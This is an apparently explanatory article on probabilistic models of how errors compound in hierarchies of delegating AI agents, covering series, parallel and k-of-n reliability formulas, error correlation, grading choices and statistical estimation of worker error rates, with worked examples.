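# Probabilistic models of error compounding in hierarchies of AI agents

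## Delegation trees and the probabilities needed to describe them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, then software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model uses to choose its next action. An agent can also delegate part of its task to another agent, which can split that part and delegate the pieces in turn, forming a hierarchy. A mistake anywhere in the hierarchy can reach the final result. Probabilistic models of error compounding estimate the chance that the final result is right, using how often each agent errs, which results depend on which, how results are checked along the way, and how much the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

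Delegation can help a great deal, but it can also reduce accuracy. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system built on the company's language model, Claude, in which one agent directs several others. It outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave four models short lists of facts to look up on the web, and compared one agent doing every lookup with an agent that had to delegate them. Across 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, forced delegation was less accurate in 21 and more accurate in 10. The two findings are probably compatible. Anthropic's system did best on questions that require wide searching, where extra agents can read much more, while one agent can look up four or five facts alone.

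### From brief to report

Suppose an agent is asked to compare the privacy laws of France and Japan. It assigns France to a second agent and Japan to a third. Each of those two assigns the statutes to one new agent and the court decisions to another, so seven agents share the work.

The agent at the top, called the orchestrator or root, receives the task, divides it and writes the final result. The two country agents are leads, which receive part of the task, delegate it and report upward. The four agents at the bottom are workers, which do a subtask and delegate nothing. Depth is the number of reporting steps between a worker and the root. It is two here, because a finding about French case law goes to the French lead and then to the root. Fan-out is the number of agents that report directly to one agent, which is two for the root and for each lead. A tree with four leads and five workers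 under each lead has the same depth but 25 agents, including the root.

Developers have their own names for these positions in the tree. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, calls the agents that split a goal "planners" and the agents that execute the pieces "workers", and no agent does both (Lin, 2026, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). Anthropic calls the root agent of its research system the "lead agent".

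An agent that can delegate could in principle delegate forever, so depth needs a stopping rule. *LCM* (2026), a design for managing what agents hold in memory, requires each nested delegation to cover strictly less than the task above it. The rule exempts parallel agents because they add fan-out but not depth. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a fixed cap instead. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* puts the cap at five levels below the main conversation, and the more recent *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) puts it at three, with twenty agents running at once by default.

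Delegation begins with a brief, which Anthropic describes as the "only channel from parent to subagent" in its kit for building agents. The subagent normally starts with a fresh context (the text available to a model as it works). It sees neither the earlier conversation nor the files the parent has read, though it may load standing project instructions. The brief must contain everything else it needs, so the handbook calls for the exact question, the permitted sources and tools, the form of the answer, the criteria for success, and the point at which to stop and report uncertainty.

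The agent then works in its own context and sends a report, usually just its final message, to the agent above it, which doesn't see the searches, dead ends and doubts behind it. This is largely intentional, because a long context full of irrelevant detail can make a model perform worse. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a support agent that needs a customer's order history. A second agent reads more than 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of records and passes on the 50 to 100 that matter.

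In a handoff, an agent passes on work through a brief, note or report instead of the full context. The seven-agent tree has twelve handoffs, six briefs going down and six reports coming up, and information can be lost at each one. Anthropic compares this loss to the game of telephone.

The information lost between agents may be the only sign of an error. In the experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues, one orchestrator had to find the release year of *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel, but its brief to the worker asked for a film of that title. The worker found the novel three times in its search results but still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator gave 1913 as its answer. This is a silent error, a wrong output that passes up the tree with no sign that it is wrong. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes such outputs as "wrong but well formed".

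Some errors are reported when they happen, and software can be changed to report more of them. When an overloaded server cut off one of Claude Code's agents, older versions could return the error text as though it were the agent's findings. Newer versions report a failure, so the agent above can try again. A fix like this would not have caught the 1913 guess, because nothing in the software had broken.

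### Error rates, conditions and coincidences

The error rate, ε, is the probability that one agent's output on one subtask is wrong. It is a probability because the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. If ε is 0.1, an agent will get about 10 of 100 subtasks wrong. The value of ε depends on what counts as wrong. Stojanovska and colleagues counted a growth rate as correct if it was within 0.1 percentage points of the official figure. Tunctürk and colleagues, whose agents read hazard statements from chemical-safety pages, counted an answer as wrong unless the whole set of statements matched the record. The same agents would have had a lower ε under a looser definition.

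A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. For example, when websites refused access, the single agents that Stojanovska and colleagues tested still got about 73% of the affected items right, while agents under forced delegation got 54%. An agent that sees the refusal can look elsewhere, but an orchestrator may never be told of it. Stojanovska and colleagues claim only that these lost warnings may contribute to the gap, and how much they contribute is uncertain. Refusals were also more common under delegation (17% of page visits against 13%), so the 73% and 54% describe somewhat different sets of items.

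Two events are independent when knowing whether one happened does not change the probability of the other. In the same experiments, whether an orchestrator repeated a request was nearly independent of whether the worker's answer was correct. On facts too recent for the models to have learned in training, orchestrators sent the same subtask out again after 8.6% of all worker answers and after 8.8% of the correct ones. They openly challenged 3.2% of answers overall but only 0.2% of correct ones. A challenge is therefore good evidence that an answer is wrong, while a repeated request is almost no evidence. Both were rare, which fits the view of Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, that agents typically accept flawed input from one another uncritically.

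The probability that independent events all occur is the product of their probabilities. If two agents each err on a tenth of subtasks, independently, both err on the same one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes this independence for two calls to a model with different random seeds (the numbers that fix its random choices), so both calls err with probability *p*², where *p* is the error rate of one call. Different seeds do make the calls take different paths, but both calls use the same trained model and share any false belief it acquired in training.

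An agent's average error rate does not determine how often two copies of it will fail on the same subtask. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random equally often. If two copies of an agent with an error rate of 0.1 fail independently and at random, both will be wrong on about 10 subtasks in 1,000. If the agent always fails on the same hard tenth, both will be wrong on 100.

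Error correlation, ρ, places real pairs between those extremes. It measures how much more often two agents are wrong on the same item than independent agents would be, on a scale where 0 is independent and 1 is identical. For two agents with the same error rate,

P(both wrong) = ε² + ρ · ε(1 − ε).

Dividing by ε gives ε + ρ(1 − ε), the probability that the second agent is wrong given that the first is wrong. The values for ε = 0.1 are as follows.

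| Error correlation ρ | Both wrong, per 1,000 subtasks | Chance the second is wrong, given that the first is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 55% |
| 1 | 100 | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the joint failures, and there is good reason to expect some correlation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all running on the same model, that started work on a game simultaneously. Eighteen of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". The episode shows how similar the choices of copies can be when nothing forces them to match, but it gives no value for ρ because a branch name is not an error.

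Measuring the correlation takes more data than one might think. In the chemical-safety study, on substances with several hazard statements, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash failed 7 of 69 runs and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, failed 30 of 70. If their failures were independent, Qwen would be expected to fail about three of the seven cases Gemini failed (7 × 30/70), but it failed none of them. This is weak evidence that their errors are unusually diverse, because there were only seven substances, and Gemini's failures all came from one and Qwen's from three others. If chance alone had determined which substances each model failed on, there would still have been a 4/7 probability of no overlap. The failures cluster by substance, so the effective sample for measuring correlation is closer to seven than to seventy.

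Logarithms enter because success chances multiply along a chain of dependent work, and products are awkward to reason about. Suppose a result needs three steps to go right, with chances of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, each given that the steps before it went right. The chance that all three do is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.846. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so one can instead give each step its log-loss, minus the natural logarithm of its success probability, and add:

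0.010 + 0.051 + 0.105 ≈ 0.167, and e^(−0.167) ≈ 0.846.

From the sum, it is easy to see that the last step accounts for about 63% of the loss. For small error rates, the log-loss also almost equals the error rate (0.010 for an error rate of 0.01), which makes rough mental arithmetic possible.

### Dividing work and duplicating it

A lead with two workers can represent two different arrangements. In one, the lead divides the job, so one worker researches the statutes, the other researches the court decisions, and the report needs both. In the other, both workers research the statutes and the lead compares their answers. Commercial products use both arrangements. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists xAI's Grok 4 Heavy as a system that sets several agents on the same task, and Claude Code as one that delegates subtasks.

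Divided work is in series, which means every part must be right for the whole to be right, so each new part is another place to fail. Duplicated work is parallel, or redundant, so the whole can survive some of the copies being wrong. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes an architecture for networks of agents, gives formulas for both cases. If two independent agents have success chances r₁ and r₂, both succeed with probability r₁r₂, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂). At 0.9 each, these probabilities are 81% and 99%. The 99% somewhat overstates the benefit of duplication, because the lead still has to pick the correct answer when the two workers disagree.

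With ρ = 0.5 in the same example, the chance that at least one copy is right falls from 99% to 94.5%, because the copies tend to fail together. For divided work, if errors on the two parts have the same correlation, the chance that both are right rises from 81% to 85.5%, because the failures are concentrated in fewer jobs. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the reliability of a chain of parts and overestimates that of a set of copies.

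Duplication also protects only against errors that arise below the point where the work splits. Tunctürk and colleagues note that copies of the final agent cannot mask an error they all receive from the same earlier stage. In another lookup from *Lost in Delegation*, an orchestrator was asked about the 2026 novel *The Night We Met* but sent a worker to date the Lord Huron song of that name. The worker correctly returned 2015. Five workers with that brief would very likely have agreed on 2015, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

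A vague brief can also turn divided work into duplicated work by accident. Anthropic's research system at first gave workers instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, one worker investigated the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The lead agent had tried to divide the work, but the result was a gap in coverage and a duplicate that it had no plan to use as a cross-check.

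The mathematics used here is older than language models. Reliability engineers developed series and parallel calculations for machines whose parts fail at known rates. Voting theory, which goes back to Condorcet in the eighteenth century, covers when a majority is more reliable than its members. In the 1950s, John von Neumann studied how to compute reliably with unreliable components. Agents fit these older models imperfectly, because they come without a specified failure rate and copies of one language model can't be treated as separately built parts. The older models are still useful to someone running agents, because they turn a choice such as whether to pay for a better worker or a second opinion into a comparison of two success probabilities, with explicit assumptions.

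## Working out what must go right for the whole task to succeed

Suppose a company asks an orchestrator for a table of the data-protection rules in twenty countries. The orchestrator gives a region to each of four leads, and each lead gives one country to each of five workers. Each lead merges its workers' findings into a regional report, and the orchestrator merges the four reports into the table. A worker gets its country wrong 5% of the time. A lead spoils its region 2% of the time even when all five findings are right, and the orchestrator spoils the table 1% of the time even when all four reports are right. These rates are illustrative, and estimating real ones is a separate problem. To calculate from them how often the task succeeds, one must first decide what result the company would accept.

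### What counts as success

A lawyer who will file the table with a regulator needs all twenty rows to be right. An analyst deciding where to open an office might need only eighteen. An assistant who will check every row anyway cares about the share of rows that need no correction. If a lead's error ruins all five rows of its region and the root's error ruins the whole table, the same tree does poorly by the lawyer's standard but well by the assistant's.

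| Criterion | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 rows right | 0.95^20 × 0.98^4 × 0.99 | 33% chance |
| At least 18 rows right | 0.925 × 0.98^4 × 0.99 | 84% chance |
| Average share of rows right | 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 | 92% of rows |

Real systems show similar gaps. *WideSearch* (2025), a benchmark in which agents fill in tables from the web, scores whether the whole table is right and also scores its rows and individual items. There, 83.9% of the items returned by a multi-agent system called *SearchOS-V1* (2026) were right, but only 59.0% of its rows were. If errors were independent, rows of three items would be right about this often (0.839^3 ≈ 0.59). If the typical table has more than three columns, the wrong items must cluster in the same rows. Whole tables are even harder to get right. On *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a similar Korean benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got less than a fifth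 of tables exactly right.

An all-or-nothing criterion can also change which system looks better. On the Korean benchmark, Solar-Open-2-preview completed 9.7% of tables and GPT-5.4-mini only 5.7%, although GPT-5.4-mini had the higher row score (33.3 against 24.4). Solar got a few short tables perfect and did badly on the rest. Short tables are easier to complete because there are fewer rows to get right. If a system has a 90% chance of getting each row right, independently of the others, it will complete 59% of five-row tables and about 0.5% of fifty-row tables.

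The cutoff matters even when the score is a percentage. *EverydayBench* (2026) grades agents on everyday digital work and passes runs that score at least 85%, which 31.72% do. The pass rate would be 53.86% with a cutoff of 75% and 7.38% with a cutoff of 95%. The ranking of the systems hardly changes between cutoffs of 75% and 90%, so the choice of cutoff matters more for predicting how often a system will succeed than for choosing between two systems. A run that fails a strict criterion may still have produced useful work. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks on research work, failed runs still passed 52–66% of their test cases on average.

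### Formulas for series, parallel and k-of-n

When every part must be right, the success chances multiply. For *n* parts with independent errors,

P(all right) = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − εₙ).

Under Lusser's law, named after the engineer Robert Lusser, the probability that a series of independent steps all succeed is the product of their individual probabilities of success. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly applies the law to agents that work one after another. If each of ten agents succeeds 98% of the time, all ten succeed 81.7% of the time.

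When one right copy is enough, the group fails only if every copy is wrong, so

P(at least one right) = 1 − ε₁ε₂ … εₙ.

Three independent workers with error rates of 5% would all be wrong only once in 8,000 subtasks.

The word "parallel" is ambiguous here because programmers also use it for agents that run at the same time. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, use the series product even for agents that run at the same time, if the task needs both outputs. The twenty workers in the example are in series under the lawyer's criterion, even if they all run at once.

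Many tasks fall between these extremes and need at least *k* of *n* parts. Take one particular set of *j* parts. The chance that exactly those parts are right and the others wrong is (1 − ε)^j · ε^(n − j), if all have the same error rate and err independently. There are C(n, j) such sets, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* things from *n*. Adding up the acceptable cases gives

P(at least k right) = Σ C(n, j) · (1 − ε)^j · ε^(n − j), for j from k to n.

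For the twenty workers, the chance of no errors is 0.358, of exactly one 0.377, and of exactly two 0.189, so one wrong country is slightly more likely than none. The three add up to 0.925, the chance that at least 18 workers are right. The leads remain in series, because one bad lead removes five rows and leaves at most fifteen. If fifteen rows were enough, the table could still be acceptable without one region as long as the other fifteen workers were all right, and the chance of success would rise to about 95%.

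The average share of correct rows is easier to calculate. A row is correct if its worker, its lead and the root are all correct, which has probability 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.92. This is also the average share, and because averages add whether or not the rows are independent, it would be the same if all the workers tended to fail on the same days. It would also be the same for a table of two hundred countries with the same three error rates.

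### Evaluating a tree from the workers up

The formulas combine. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, part of an engineering handbook from the US standards institute, treats series, parallel and *k*-of-*n* arrangements as building blocks for larger systems. The method NIST gives is to replace a group of components with a single component that has the same reliability, and to repeat this until only one component is left. For a tree of agents, this means starting at the bottom and applying one rule at each agent:

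R(agent) = (1 − ε of the agent) × P(enough of the reports it receives are right).

A worker receives no reports, so its R is 1 − ε. For an agent higher up, the second factor comes from the series, parallel or *k*-of-*n* formula, with each report's R replacing 1 − ε. When all twenty rows must be right, the example works out as follows.

- Each worker: R = 0.95.
- Each lead with its five workers: R = 0.98 × 0.95^5 ≈ 0.758.
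- The root with its four leads: R = 0.99 × 0.758^4 ≈ 0.327.

The whole table is right about 33% of the time, even though no agent in the tree errs more than 5% of the time. Most of the failure risk comes from the workers, which contribute 1.026 to the total log-loss, or 92% of it. The leads contribute 0.081 and the root 0.010. Perfect leads and a perfect root would raise success only to 36%.

The rule also handles mixed arrangements. Suppose each country goes to two independent workers and the lead always recognizes a right answer. Each pair then has R = 1 − 0.05^2 = 0.9975, each region has R = 0.98 × 0.9975^5 ≈ 0.968, and the whole task has R ≈ 0.87. If the same forty workers each covered a different country instead, they would produce a fully correct table only 12% of the time. The 87% is optimistic, since real copies share mistakes and real leads sometimes pick the wrong answer.

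The reduction works for many systems but, as NIST notes, not all. It fails when one agent's output feeds two branches. If one worker summarizes an EU regulation for two of the leads, multiplying the two regions' probabilities counts that worker's possible error twice. The remedy is to evaluate the tree once assuming the shared summary is right and once assuming it is wrong, then average the two results, weighted by the probability of each case.

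The same calculation also gives the worker error rate ε needed to reach a target success rate. If the leads and the root make no errors, 90% success requires (1 − ε)^20 = 0.9, so ε = 1 − 0.9^(1/20) ≈ 0.53%, about a tenth of the workers' current error rate.

### Adding a level and widening the fan-out

In a series tree, each agent multiplies the probability of success by a factor below one, so the effect of a change depends on how many agents it adds and how often they err. The table below shows the effect of changing one thing at a time while keeping the other error rates fixed.

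| Tree | Agents | Chance that all is right |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 25 | 32.7% |
| No leads; the root directs all 20 workers | 21 | 35.5% |
| Two extra managers (2% error) between the root and the leads | 27 | 31.4% |
| Six workers per lead | 29 | 26.7% |
| Ten workers per lead | 45 | 11.7% |
| Each worker becomes a lead (2% error) with five workers of its own | 125 | 0.4% |

Adding depth alone lowers success only slightly. The two extra managers multiply it by 0.98^2, which takes off just over a percentage point. Widening lowers success more because it adds agents at the bottom, where there are many and they err most. The last row combines the two changes and makes the doubtful assumption that a worker researching a fifth of a country errs as often as one researching a whole country. If the error rate fell in proportion, to 1%, success would be 22%, still below the original 33%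 because of the twenty new leads. To match the original 33%, workers would need an error rate of about 0.62%, an eightfold reduction, on subtasks only five times smaller. The second row similarly assumes that the root's error rate stays the same, but a root that merges twenty reports may well err more often than one that merges four.

The chance that at least one of N agents errs is roughly Nε, as long as Nε is no more than about 0.2. For twenty agents with an error rate of 0.5%, this gives 10%, against an exact 9.5%. At 1% it gives 20% against 18.2%, but at 5% it gives 100% against 64%. For larger Nε, e^(−Nε) is a better estimate of the chance that every agent succeeds. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a proof that this estimate is never below the exact value, (1 − ε)^N. For a tree with mixed error rates, the sum of the rates replaces Nε. In the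 running example the sum is 1.09, and e^(−1.09) is 33.6%, close to the exact 32.7%.

Unlike the exact product, the crude sum gives a valid bound even when errors aren't independent. *Raven* (2026), a proposal for combining agent systems, proves without assuming independence that the chance of failure is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, each taken given that the earlier steps went right. The same bound holds for ordinary average error rates, because the chance that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their chances. Twenty workers with error rates of 0.50%, under perfect leads and a perfect root, therefore all succeed at least 90% of the time, however their errors are related. The target under independence was 0.53%, so a slightly stricter target removes the need for the assumption.

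### When the product is a bound and not a law

The figure of 33% assumes that errors are independent, that all agents at the same level are equally likely to err, that no agent repairs another's error, and that any error makes the whole task fail. The assumption of equal error rates matters least. If half the workers erred 1% of the time and half 9%, the workers' factor would be 35.2% instead of 35.8%.

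The other assumptions can move the answer a long way, though often in a known direction. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, considers a chain of *d* agents, each wrong with probability V₁ when someone attacks the system. The proof uses nothing specific to attacks, so it covers ordinary errors as well. If errors are independent and equally likely, and the chain's result is wrong exactly when at least one agent is wrong, the chain fails with probability

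V_d = 1 − (1 − V₁)^d.

Now suppose that later agents can sometimes repair earlier errors, but that right outputs from every agent still guarantee a right result. Every failed chain then contains at least one error, while some chains that contain errors succeed. Failures are a subset of the cases with an error, so

V_d ≤ 1 − (1 − V₁)^d.

This argument doesn't depend on the order of the agents, so it also applies to trees. If some errors are repaired, the 67% failure rate in the running example becomes an upper bound.

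Errors that tend to occur together usually lower the failure rate of a series as well. But Maloyan warns that, with three or more agents, correlations between pairs don't determine whether the failure rate rises or falls. For example, three agents could each be wrong half the time, with any two independent but the number of wrong agents always odd. The product rule gives a 12.5% chance that all three are right, but they never are. This pattern is unlikely in practice, but it shows why pairwise measurements can't guarantee the bound.

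The bound also requires that correct outputs combine into a correct result, and delegation can easily violate this condition. If the root fails to assign a country, every worker can complete its subtask correctly and the table will still be incomplete. The simplest way to keep the bound is to attribute such errors to the agent that divided the work. The error rates of the leads and the root must then include mistakes in dividing work, briefing agents and merging results.

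In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the product rule directly, but on single agents rather than trees. They built chains of up to twenty dependent subtasks in simulated web services, ran 19 models on them, and compared the results with the product of each model's pass rates on the separate subtasks. For chains of two, the product rule predicted a pass rate of 84.3%, and the models achieved 84.4%. For chains of twenty, it predicted 41.4%, and the models achieved 74.4%. These figures exclude two groups of tasks that contained chains no model could pass.

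Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the grader checked only the last subtask and the earlier steps the result depended on, so some errors weren't fatal. Second, a model that can handle the early parts of a simulated service can usually handle the later parts, so errors weren't independent. How much each contributed is unknown. The second effect may be weaker in a tree, whose workers start with fresh contexts, but workers that run on the same model still share its strengths and weaknesses. Their result is a good reason to treat 33% as a pessimistic baseline.

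However, repair is hard to count on. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample leaves out every run that an agent rescued, so it can't show how often repair works, but it does show that contrary evidence in the record is a poor substitute for a designed check.

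Whether an error is fatal depends partly on how the team of agents is organized. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes experiments that deliberately lost or corrupted messages between agents. Flat teams still succeeded in 53.0% of the affected runs, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to alternative paths that preserved the information in flat teams. In a hierarchy where each report has only one route, the assumption that every error is fatal seems nearly correct, at least for message faults.

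Errors can also make further errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. When every error is fatal, this doesn't change the chance that the whole task succeeds, because only the first error matters. The general form of the series product uses each step's chance of failure given that no earlier step failed. An average error rate that includes steps after an error would understate the system's chance of success.

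### Usual modelling mistakes

Leaving out the agents that merge the workers' results is a simple mistake that overstates the chance of success. In the running example the difference is small, 36% instead of 33%, because the workers are so unreliable. It matters more as the workers improve. Even with perfect workers, the tree would succeed only 0.98^4 × 0.99, or 91%, of the time. To reach 90% with the leads and root as they are, workers could err on only about one subtask in 1,400, compared with one in 190 if the leads and root were perfect.

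Duplicated work also needs a merging step, which Tunctürk and colleagues include in their analysis. Let θ be the probability that the vote-counting step fails, and Φ the probability that too many agents fail for the vote to succeed. The system then fails with probability θ + (1 − θ)Φ. More agents can reduce Φ, but the total never falls below θ. With a perfect voter, the predicted failure rate of their three-model system was 3.5–6.1%. With a voter that fails 5% of the time, it was 8.3–10.8%, hardly better than the 8.2–12.6% for the middle model alone. In their 90 trials, the only vote that went wrong came after a server error had removed one of the three answers. Their formula did not include this case.

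The last step can fail even when everything before it has succeeded. On the twenty-subtask chains, Wan and colleagues found that 169 of 219 failing runs had left the simulated service in the correct state and then given a wrong or incomplete final answer. Nearly all of these 169 runs came from two of the nine simulated services, so the risk of failing at the last step depends on the kind of task.

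The model may need a separate factor for the software around the agents. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator, and the software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A probabilistic model that includes only the agents' mistakes leaves out such failures.

The opposite mistake is to count the same error twice. Someone who measures a lead by checking its finished regional reports will find an error rate of about 24%, because those reports already contain the workers' mistakes. Multiplying by the workers' success rates again would lower the estimated chance that the whole tree succeeds from 33% to 12%. A lead's error rate should come from cases where its workers' findings were right.

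The error rate and the final check must also use the same definition of "wrong". If the 5% error rate includes only countries where a worker misstated the main rule, but the lawyer rejects a table for any wrong date or fine, then 95% is the wrong success rate to raise to the twentieth power.

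## Estimating one worker's error rate

Predicting how well a real tree will perform requires a measured error rate in place of the assumed 5%. The obvious method is to give a worker subtasks with known answers and count the failures, but the count can change several-fold depending on how failure is defined.

### The grading rule

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) tested a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on 100 arithmetic word problems, twice each, at five context lengths. Each problem took six operations and had a whole-number answer. They lengthened the context with prose that contained no digits, presented as material from earlier in the session. At the top, they instructed the model to end with a line giving its answer in a fixed format.

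| Context (tokens) | Wrong number | Answer line missing | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% | 29.5% |

The model's arithmetic was about as good with 63,000 tokens of context as with 107, but the model often left out the answer line. At the longest context, 51 responses lacked the line, and 47 of those still had the right number.

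Twenty workers with an error rate of 6% would all succeed 29% of the time. With an error rate of 29.5%, they would all succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts. The applicable rate depends on what reads the output. A program that looks for the answer line will fail on all 51 responses, while a lead that reads the whole report can probably find the number in most of them. The definition of "wrong" should therefore reflect whether the recipient can use the output.

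Grading mistakes can also change the estimated error rate. Anchan and Sen tried a cruder grader that took the last whole number in each response as the answer. It sometimes picked out a remainder instead, so the same responses produced different error rates. The flat arithmetic rate may be specific to this test, since irrelevant prose is fairly easy to ignore. On a ledger task whose steps depended on earlier entries, the same model got worse as its context grew.

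### How many trials are enough

Suppose a team tests a worker on 100 countries and finds five wrong reports. The estimate is 5%, but a worker with a true error rate of 3% or 9% could easily have produced the same count. If ε̂ is the observed failure rate in n independent trials, a rough 95% confidence interval is

ε̂ ± 1.96 · √(ε̂(1 − ε̂)/n).

This formula works badly when there are few failures. The Wilson interval is more reliable:

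(ε̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(ε̂(1 − ε̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For five failures in 100 trials, the interval for ε runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. In the running example, with four leads and twenty workers, the chance that the whole table is right is 59% at the lower rate and 9% at the higher one. The earlier figure of 33% lies between these, but a test of 100 countries leaves a wide range. If the team found 50 failures in 1,000 trials, the interval would be 3.8% to 6.5%, and the predicted chance for the table would fall between 42% and 24%.

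Both formulas assume that trials are independent, but repeated attempts at the same item usually aren't. Anchan and Sen collected 200 responses at each length from only 100 problems, so they computed their intervals by resampling whole problems instead of single responses. For 11 failures in 200, this gave 2.5% to 9.0%, close to the simple formula's 2.3% to 8.7%. The difference would be much larger for ten problems with twenty attempts each. In the worst case, if every attempt at a problem had the same outcome, those 200 attempts would provide no more information than ten. Testing more items is usually a better use of money than repeating the same ones.

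A worker that makes no errors in a test may still have a substantial error rate. A worker with error rate ε has a (1 − ε)^100 chance of making no errors in 100 independent trials, and this chance is still 5% when ε is about 3%. More generally, after n trials without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on ε is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a job needs twenty workers to all be right, and each has an independent 3% error rate, the system will fail about 46% of the time, even though each worker could plausibly have had a perfect score on 100 test items.

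The rule also shows that verifying a very low error rate takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a worker meets the earlier target of 0.53%, which gives a 90% chance that all twenty workers succeed, a team needs about 565 trials with no failures, or about 900 with one. The test items must also be almost free of mistakes, because if 2% of them were broken, even a perfect agent would appear to fail 2% of the time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that measuring the length of task an agent can do with 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled.

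### Working back from whole runs

Sometimes the only data are on whole runs. If a run has n steps, all of which must be right, and succeeds with probability S, then the error rate per step, assuming it is constant and the steps are independent, is

ε = 1 − S^(1/n).

A worker that completes 80% of its 30-step subtasks has an error rate of about 0.74% per step. At that rate, it should complete 64% of 60-step subtasks. Estimating a worker's error rate from the success rate of a whole tree requires first dividing out the success rates of the leads and the root. If the running example produced a fully correct table in 32.7% of runs, the probability that all 20 workers succeed would be 0.327/(0.98^4 × 0.99) ≈ 0.358. The twentieth root of 0.358 is 0.95, which recovers the 5% error rate per worker.

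Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same relationship to find how long a task an agent can complete. With accuracy p per step, the number of steps it can do with success rate s is

H = ln s / ln p.

At 99% accuracy per step, an agent can do 69 steps with a 50% chance of success. At 99.5% it can do 138. Halving a small error rate about doubles the number of steps an agent can do with the same chance of success, so an improvement that looks minor on a test of single steps can make success on long tasks much more likely.

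An error rate inferred from whole runs includes the effect of any recovery along the way, so it can be much lower than a rate measured on separate steps. The models that Wan and colleagues tested passed 74.4% of chains of twenty subtasks, compared with a predicted 41.4%. These pass rates correspond to error rates of about 1.5% and 4.3% per subtask. The 1.5% rate is better for predicting more chains of the same kind, but it would probably be too low for a tree whose workers can't repair one another's mistakes.

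### A constant hazard and a half-life

Workers' subtasks can take anything from a minute to a day, so a single value of ε won't cover them all. The simplest way to relate errors to length is a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent's hazard rate is roughly the same for each minute that a human would need for the task. An agent's chance of success then decays like a radioactive isotope:

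S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where t is the human time for the task and T₅₀, the half-life, is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. To succeed 80% of the time, it must stick to tasks about a third as long as its half-life. For 90% the fraction is about a seventh, and for 99% it is about a seventieth.

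Ord compared this with data from METR, which measures how long human experts take on software and research tasks and then runs agents on the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% success rate on tasks of 59 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of 15 minutes. The ratio of the shorter length to the longer is 0.25. A constant hazard predicts 0.32, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across six agents, the exponential curve fitted about as well overall as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. The exponential curve fitted human results less well. Humans succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was above 20%.

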